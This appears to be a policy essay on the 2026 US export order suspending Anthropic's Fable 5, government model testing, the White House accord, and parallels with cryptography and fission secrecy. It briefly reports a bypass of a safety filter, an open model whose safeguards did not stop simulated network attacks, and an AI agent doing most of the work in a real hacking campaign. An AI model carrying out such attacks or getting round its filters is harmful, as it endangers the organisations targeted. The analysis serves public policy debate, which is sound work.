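David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown the government a way past Fable 5's filter. By his account, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Sacks as saying that the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

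An official gave Axios a different explanation, which is quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. If that was the aim, a better filter would not have been enough, and Anthropic could have done little to get the order lifted sooner.

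In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described only a narrow bypass, and only verbally. Testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours in total testing the filter before the launch. Hundreds of millions of people used the model, and the company thought that recalling it over one narrow bypass set a standard that would essentially halt new releases across the industry if applied to everyone.

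Anthropic has the better public evidence on how serious the bypass was, since it named weaker models that could find the same flaws. Whether it refused a reasonable request is less clear, because neither side has published the messages they exchanged before the letter. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to ask when officials first raised their concerns, whether they asked for a voluntary pause, and how long Anthropic had to respond (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

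### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department can use one to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department had often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the public evidence gave some support to concerns about this risk, but found no precedent for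 using this power against all foreigners worldwide.

The department also had to treat using a model as exporting it. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, while the trained parameters stay on the company's servers. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

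The department's best argument may rest on distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Foreign users could copy some of the model's abilities this way without seeing its parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that the rules already exempt a similar case. Showing a program's object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

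Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that the model's answers are the export. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack program for a foreign user, the text might itself be controlled technology. This theory is more plausible, but it would support a ban only on certain answers, while the letter restricted the models as a whole.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, before a court had ruled on whether they were lawful. It had also changed its rules during the encryption cases, before the judges had finished deciding them.

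Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. S&P Global (2026) reported that the State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications but do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Other agencies therefore scrutinise a company that applies for a licence more than one that is suddenly told it needs one.

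### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. A further letter on 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days, and access returned on 1 July.

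Anthropic had trained a new classifier by then. It also published four commitments. It would give officials earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' filters. It would tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

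Anthropic described these promises partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, and it had already called for more government oversight, so it might have made similar promises anyway. But it was negotiating while the government kept Anthropic's best product off the market, so the promises are poor evidence of what it would have chosen freely.

Before GPT-5.6 launched, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model's release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called this the first such request to an American company. OpenAI had expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but not that the government would approve each customer, with a limit of around 20 at launch (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

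Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI complied and described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the public launch followed in July. Nobody has reported an explicit threat against OpenAI, but the company could see the risk of refusing because Fable 5 was still offline when the request came.

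### The request about British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, much as the American centre does. The Trump administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the institute before release. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn this request. The companies and the President's representatives did not immediately comment, so the story depends on one newspaper's reporting.

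Such a request is reasonable on security grounds, because each additional tester is another place a model could leak from. But Britain is a close ally, and a second government's tests are one of the few ways to catch a mistake by the first. If American testers overlooked or exaggerated a dangerous ability, the British might notice. A developer could also use the British findings to dispute an American verdict, since the June order provides no appeal.

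Companies may have found the request hard to refuse even if no law required them to comply. British testers are foreign nationals, and the Commerce Department had claimed in June that letting a foreign national use a model could require a licence. A company that ignored the request would have risked a second letter based on the same claim.

The reversal is good news for independent testing, but the administration made and withdrew the request without publishing a rule. Two days after the *Telegraph* story, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the unsettled questions about the August framework. Developers can't plan a joint British and American test very far ahead if permission depends on what the administration currently prefers.

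### The accord of 29 September

In September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. The accord followed the summer's hacking accidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

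1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should prevent the model from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

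The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A signatory that skipped its audit would face some embarrassment but no fine under the accord. The document mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

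The four layers are sensible. The outside auditor might find faults that the company's own staff had missed or chosen not to report, and a board committee could insist that the company fix them. However, the accord leaves the companies to agree on detailed standards among themselves, so an auditor may be checking a company against rules that the company helped to write.

This accord is much closer to voluntary than the June negotiations were, but it is easier to ignore. None of its reported terms would protect a company from another export order, even if the company followed all four layers. The companies have accepted duties without the predictable treatment that might make those duties worthwhile.

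Ten days later the President's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, although the detailed practices that federal agencies published that month were voluntary. Officials should avoid mixing mandatory and voluntary language, because a company's lawyers will usually tell it to treat an unclear "must" as an order, particularly after what happened in June.

### The testing centre and the White House

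Kessler told the House committee that the order against Anthropic "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI. Anthropic says the centre's researchers had praised the company's filters. Both accounts could be true, since a strong filter can still have a weakness that worries officials. But the government has not published the assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether the centre recommended the order or only supplied some of the facts.

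The centre also tested GPT-5.6 before the model's public launch. Its findings can now affect whether a company can sell its main product, so the centre's independence matters more than it did when the centre only gave technical advice.

There were signs of political interest in the centre before the informal reporting to a White House office that PBS News described in November. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days, according to Tom's Hardware. In May the details of the testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI disappeared from the government's website soon after the department announced them. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the reason was unclear.

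The President is in charge of the Commerce Department, and a White House office that coordinates AI policy has good reasons to want test results quickly. The problem with informal contact is that if a result changes after a telephone call, there may be no record of who asked for the change. A company in a dispute with the White House could then doubt even an honest verdict, and a favourable verdict for a company on good terms with the White House would not reassure anybody. The centre could reduce these doubts by fixing its test plan before a model arrives, keeping the original results and recording every contact with the White House about the results.

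### Whether this amounts to licensing

If a licence is permission that a person must have before doing something, the United States does not license AI models, because a developer can legally release one without review. A White House official made this argument in July, after reports that the government had given GPT-5.6 a "green light". The official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official also pointed out that the June order rules out mandatory licensing.

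The Center for American Progress argues that the government's actions together have the same effect in practice as a licence, although none creates one alone. Officials have set the standards a model must meet, decided who gets it early and influenced when the public can use it. The organisation thinks OpenAI must have taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

The administration's own officials have sometimes helped this argument. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). More seriously, a congressman asked Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the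 models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order.

The Fable 5 case is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials did not punish a refusal to take part in testing. Anthropic had let the government test the model before release, and the dispute was about withdrawing it afterwards. The episode is still discouraging, because cooperating with the testers did not protect Anthropic three days later.

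On balance, the critics seem right about the largest developers. The White House is correct that these developers can legally refuse a review, but after Kessler's testimony a prudent company would assume that refusing is risky. The White House could weaken the critics' argument by pointing to a company that had declined a review, released its model on schedule and suffered no consequences.

The system may fall short even of licensing. A proper licensing law would set out the standard applicants had to meet, how long a decision would take and where they could appeal. The administration's dislike of regulation may have led it to regulate more arbitrarily. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) suggests that an administration unwilling to write broader safety rules may have only private, one-off orders to use in an emergency.

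Some of the critics want the government to have the power to stop a release. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the President. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models, under a transparent process set out in law. Under such a law, developers would lose the formal right to refuse, but they might be freer in practice than under a voluntary system backed by unpredictable threats.

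### What the Constitution allows

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have more freedom to license AI models than to classify AI research, though they consider both policies sound.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that people write to train and run a model, as well as what people write with a model's help, but not the model's weights (its trained parameters). If a court treated a model as speech, they would expect it to see licensing as an administrative prior restraint. The government may impose such a restraint if the procedure has enough safeguards, such as deadlines and court review, which the rules in Daniel Bernstein's case lacked. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", so it would be a poor template for a licensing law.

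The larger problem is legal authority. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that licensing AI models would require a new law. The June order faces a similar difficulty because it relied on a 2018 export law that does not clearly cover remote use of a model. Mark and Scher add that the usual process for writing regulations may be too slow for AI, and that a law should specify exactly when a developer becomes entitled to release a model. Otherwise, a court could not easily tell what a company had lost when officials withdrew its permission.

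Restricting research papers is much harder. Mark and Scher call classification a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The government could cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for controlling private scientific information. But a paper on a better way to train models would rarely meet the courts' test, since a reader who wanted to do harm would still need chips, data and probably months of work. The government would have a stronger case for restricting instructions for attacking a particular power grid. Commercial research may get somewhat less protection than academic work, but the law on this is unsettled.

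For most AI research, then, officials who want secrecy will have to ask for it. Physicists showed in 1940 that voluntary secrecy can work. Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers from publication, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Szilard and his colleagues understood the danger better than any official and had started the secrecy themselves. A researcher who gets an unexplained request from an agency has much less reason to agree.

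### Signs that consent is wearing thin

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details of the August framework, which leaves other developers and American allies to guess what it says. The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. A smaller developer can't make an informed decision to join if it has to join before it can read the terms.

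Officials can also use government contracts to put pressure on developers. Since February the Defense Department has been fighting in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over the terms on which the military could use its models. When the export order arrived in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The NSA, which decides which models the June order covers, is part of the same department. Even if its reviewers ignore the contract dispute, a developer that sells to the military may worry that it will lose a sale if it refuses a review.

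Companies also have reason to doubt that the government treats them equally. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the flaws in the Amazon report, but Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since officials had a specific warning about Fable 5, which was also a more capable model overall. The four House members asked the Commerce Department whether it had judged every model by the same standard and, if so, to provide the results. Another difference in treatment is that the planned reviews exclude open-weight models, which GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* also reported.

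A written agreement could deal with some of this by letting a company decline or leave without losing contracts. It could also require the department to give a participant written reasons, a deadline and a chance to respond before using export law against it, except in a real emergency. Mayer Brown suggests the department could also publish a general export control with technical thresholds once it knows which model abilities it needs to control. Every developer would then face the same rule and could see it before releasing a model.

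## Checking how far the comparison with cryptography holds

Cryptography is an obvious precedent for AI agreements, and most authors who have used it treat it as a warning against controls. Several differences between the two technologies weaken that warning.

### What other authors have taken from the record

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) made an early comparison between AI and cryptography. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The paper said that both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms rather than physical objects, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. It said these similarities might lead governments to apply the same controls to AI, which it called "a path we should avoid, or at least take very cautiously".

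They also suggested that developers could keep a powerful system on their own computers and let people use it remotely, without sharing the code. Companies did this in 2018 for services such as image recognition. Most leading American models now reach the public this way, so AI is less like cryptography than when they wrote.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, draw a similar warning from the 1990s export rules. They say the controls failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and free software while industry pressure grew. They expect open-weight models to cause the same problem and add that experts can move abroad and take their knowledge with them.

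*Restricting Dangerous Research* also concludes that a single country has trouble stopping research from spreading. But it says Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit settled that source code is protected speech. That overstates the result, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion. The law is even less settled for a model's weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway.

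In early December 2026 the NSA returned to cryptography itself. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported that the agency was considering sweeping limits on AI companies' research into ciphers, citing two people familiar with the matter. The rules might require security clearances for sensitive work and make it harder for commercial users to find weaknesses in ciphers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The government might also get a first look at findings. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their work. The headline *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) suggests that the NSA was at least partly behind the pause.

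These limits would go well beyond the 1981 scheme, which required no clearances of authors and let them ignore the NSA's advice.

### The argument from cheap copying

Woodward and Rogoyski say the usual lesson of the 1990s is that export controls struggle against software that people can copy and share at almost no cost. To get from there to the conclusion that such controls are pointless, one has to assume four things:

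1. Once a copy is out, anyone can get another for almost nothing.
2. Sooner or later, somebody will release a copy or build an equivalent.
3. People who have a copy can use it without needing anything else that is scarce.
4. A control that eventually leaks isn't worth having.

The assumption about copying is true of papers, programs and published weights. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. The assumption is not true of a model that stays on its developer's servers. Rivals can copy such a model only partly, by distillation, unless someone steals the weights.

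Whether somebody releases a copy depends partly on how many people have one. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of releasing it in a given year, independently of the others. With six holders, the chance that nobody releases it that year is 94%. With 500, it is less than 1%. But the most willing holder matters more than the average one, because a single developer that publishes its weights as a matter of policy is enough to make them public.

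A copy of PGP was easy to run because it needed only a personal computer, but a large AI model needs more hardware. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a cluster of a few chips to run. Most people couldn't run one at home, but a company, a foreign government or a criminal gang could do so by renting a server. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips and rented computing power are the obvious candidates.

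The export rules of the 1990s had some effect even though they leaked. For years after PGP reached other countries, they still limited most American mass-market programs sold abroad to 40-bit keys. Delay can also be more valuable for AI than it was for codebreaking, where it mostly postponed the NSA's loss of the ability to read encrypted messages. If a bank gets a month to repair its software before attackers get a new model, the repairs will still protect it after they have the model.

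So the argument shows that a government can't permanently contain weights that someone has published. It doesn't show much about closed models.

### Few companies, their own servers and expensive training

The AI Now Institute names six companies in the August framework, while the cryptography review had to reach a few dozen researchers at first and hundreds later. The smaller number makes an AI agreement easier to negotiate and monitor. In December the NSA had to contact only a few companies to interrupt what was probably much of the leading work.

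The small number of parties also has a drawback. A cryptographer who delayed a paper risked losing credit for a discovery, whereas an AI company that delays a model risks losing customers to a rival whose model is nearly as good. *Restricting Dangerous Research* adds that AI researchers often change employers and probably use what they learned in their previous job. On balance, having few parties still favours agreements, as long as all the main competitors join.

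Keeping models on company servers makes control much more effective. Nobody could recall Merkle's paper after Gilmore posted it, but Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours. The developer can also correct a filter, record misuse or admit only approved users. But the ability to shut off a model also makes it easier for officials to coerce the company, which can make its cooperation less voluntary.

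Officials who cut off foreign access to AI models too often may lose the power to do so if other countries respond by building their own. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. After the June export order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

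Few parties can afford to train frontier models, which also makes agreements easier to reach, whereas someone could invent a cipher with a pencil. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

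But matching last year's model quickly gets cheaper. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost $125 million two years later and about $16 million after four, even if chips did not improve. Barnett cites estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold savings a year, which puts an eight-month halving near the bottom of the range. Training costs therefore protect an agreement for a few years at most.

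### Expertise, attack and defence

In 1980 Admiral Inman could say that the government had already examined every idea academics had published. No official could plausibly say that about frontier models, which the companies understand better than the government does. Officials still know more than the companies do about nuclear weapons, and probably about some kinds of computer attack. The companies' better understanding of the models counts against a general government review of AI, but much less against a narrow review of those subjects.

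Even in cryptography, the NSA's lead may have shrunk. The News International's *US NSA weighs sweeping curbs on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) reports that the proposed limits came after the agency and American technology companies jointly announced that some major cryptographic protocols are weaker than previously thought. The NSA may have already known about these weaknesses without saying so, but it evidently considered the companies' work important enough to want to see it first.

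AI also differs from encryption in its balance of protection and harm. Encryption mainly protects its users, and the NSA worried most about losing its ability to read foreign messages. A model that is good at hacking can harm a hospital directly. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in 2025 in which an AI agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. They also cite British tests in which the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one from eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. The public therefore has a stronger reason to accept limits on AI than it had to accept limits on encryption.

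Defenders also need these abilities. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and it was repaired in time. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues that limits on finding weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports similar objections from large companies and independent experts.

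There is a good case against a long ban on publishing a cipher's weakness, because the ban doesn't fix the cipher and foreign researchers can still find the flaw. A short delay while people replace the cipher is easier to defend. These points favour giving defenders early access over keeping the weakness secret from everyone.

### Open-weight models from China

Foreign competition is the biggest limit on what an American agreement can achieve. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The British and American government testing centres compared its hacking ability with that of the leading closed models, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

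| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running code of the attacker's choice through 41 browser-engine flaws | None | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it completed an attack on a weakly defended network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The testers had also switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability, so a criminal using the public versions would get less help than the table suggests.

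If American companies withhold a hacking ability, attackers without access to their models only have to wait until an open model has it. The agreement can still provide time for repairs, but officials can't extend that time by being stricter with the companies that signed.

Limits on chip sales might extend it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that American chip controls had worked reasonably well and seemed to have weakened China's ability to maintain a frontier industry. Kimi K3, released fifteen months later, makes that assessment look optimistic, although China might have been further ahead without the controls.

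China's government could also decide to restrict open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that President Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability", and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. But Chinese companies have a commercial reason to keep releasing open models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that they give the weights away to sell related products and services.

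American companies disagree about whether to restrict open models. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, all participants in the August framework, joined a statement in July that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite to officials that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Both sides had a commercial interest. A company that sells access to a closed model, for example, benefits if its free competitors face restrictions. In the 1990s, by contrast, software companies mostly wanted looser export rules.

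### Fission papers and bird-flu papers

Physicists tried twice to keep research on nuclear fission out of print. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues in a handful of laboratories to hold back their results. The attempt collapsed after about two months because one laboratory, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, refused and published that spring.

The second attempt began in 1940, after war broke out in Europe. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which American journals sent sensitive papers, and authors agreed to withhold them. This worked for about two years, until the army took over the research and made secrecy compulsory. Many of the papers appeared only after the war, with their original submission dates, so their authors kept the credit. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for AI research.

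The secrecy delayed publication and may have contributed to the German mistake about graphite, but it did not keep the bomb from other countries. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin about it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites one historical study that describes Szilard's success as limited or ambiguous, and another that describes how Soviet spies got past the bomb project's much stricter security.

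*Restricting Dangerous Research* suggests why nuclear secrecy worked as well as it did in the early Cold War. A design could save a rival years of experiments, censors could recognise the sensitive numbers, and a bomb required large facilities that were hard to hide. Frontier AI requires somewhat similar facilities, at least for training, but censors mostly have no equivalent numbers to look for, because the same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asked.

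The bird-flu dispute involved fewer parties. By 2011 two research teams, in Rotterdam and at the University of Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 virus to spread through the air between ferrets. That December an American advisory board asked them and the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details of their methods. The teams and journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the details only to scientists who needed them, but they found none that worked. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

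Restraint on the experiments lasted longer. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. The US government paused funding for similar work from 2014 to 2017. As with the cryptography grants, officials had more influence over research they funded.

Nobody found a way to share the bird-flu methods selectively, but an AI company can let vetted users work with a closed model without giving them a copy. The failure of 1939 is less encouraging for AI, because Moonshot and other Chinese developers are in much the same position as the Paris laboratory. Physicists in several countries cooperated once they were on the same side in a war, but American and Chinese companies have no comparable reason to do so.

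### What kept the review going and what ended it

The table separates the conditions that helped the cryptography review from those that undermined it.

| Condition | Effect on the cryptography review | Present in AI now? |
|---|---|---|
| A small group whose members know one another | Helped | Yes, among closed developers |
| A reviewer who knows the subject better than the authors | Helped | Only for weapons and some kinds of hacking |
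| Little or no delay for those who take part | Helped | Partly; officials may have a model for up to 30 days |
| Fear of a stricter law | Helped | Yes, and the export order of June made it stronger |
| Large commercial demand | Undermined | Yes, from the start |
| Capable foreigners outside the scheme | Undermined | Yes, especially in China |
| Outsiders with copies they can publish | Undermined | Not for closed models, unless someone steals the weights |
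| Cheap, easy reproduction | Undermined | Not at the frontier, but within a few years |

AI agreements began with few members, as the cryptography scheme did in the early 1980s, but from the start they had the commercial pressure and foreign competition that cryptographers faced a decade later. Developers control their own servers, which is the most important protection the older scheme lacked. That control would matter much less if the best models were open.

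The list leaves out trust, which is harder to judge from outside. The NSA objected to few papers and published some early counts, while officials have not even published the rules of the AI framework. Companies that don't trust the arrangement may stay in it out of fear, but they would have a reason to leave as soon as the threat weakened.

### How much a few cases can prove

This comparison rests on very few cases. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found some authors warning that they had only one history to study and could not know what would have happened under other policies. The same is true of cryptography. The voluntary review might have lasted longer without the Clipper chip, or collapsed sooner if the NSA had objected to papers more freely.

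Three cases would be too few to estimate how often voluntary arrangements succeed, even if they were chosen at random. If two of the three had succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. These cases are also not a random sample, because people remember cryptography for the public collapse of its controls, fission for leading to the bomb, and bird flu for a dispute that reached the newspapers. If a few scientists quietly agreed to withhold something and nobody found out, historians would have no case to study.

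Authors also choose precedents whose outcomes they already know. Someone who opposes AI controls can cite cryptography, and someone who wants an international inspectorate can cite nuclear weapons. Hatz still thinks that such comparisons help show what is unlikely to work and that a difference between two technologies can itself be informative. That seems right. The cryptography record is better evidence of how an agreement might fail than of how likely it is to fail.

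The December 2026 pause on AI cryptography research could eventually provide better evidence, because nobody yet knows how it will end. Anyone who thinks the older record is a good guide can write down a prediction now of how long the pause will last and who will break it first.
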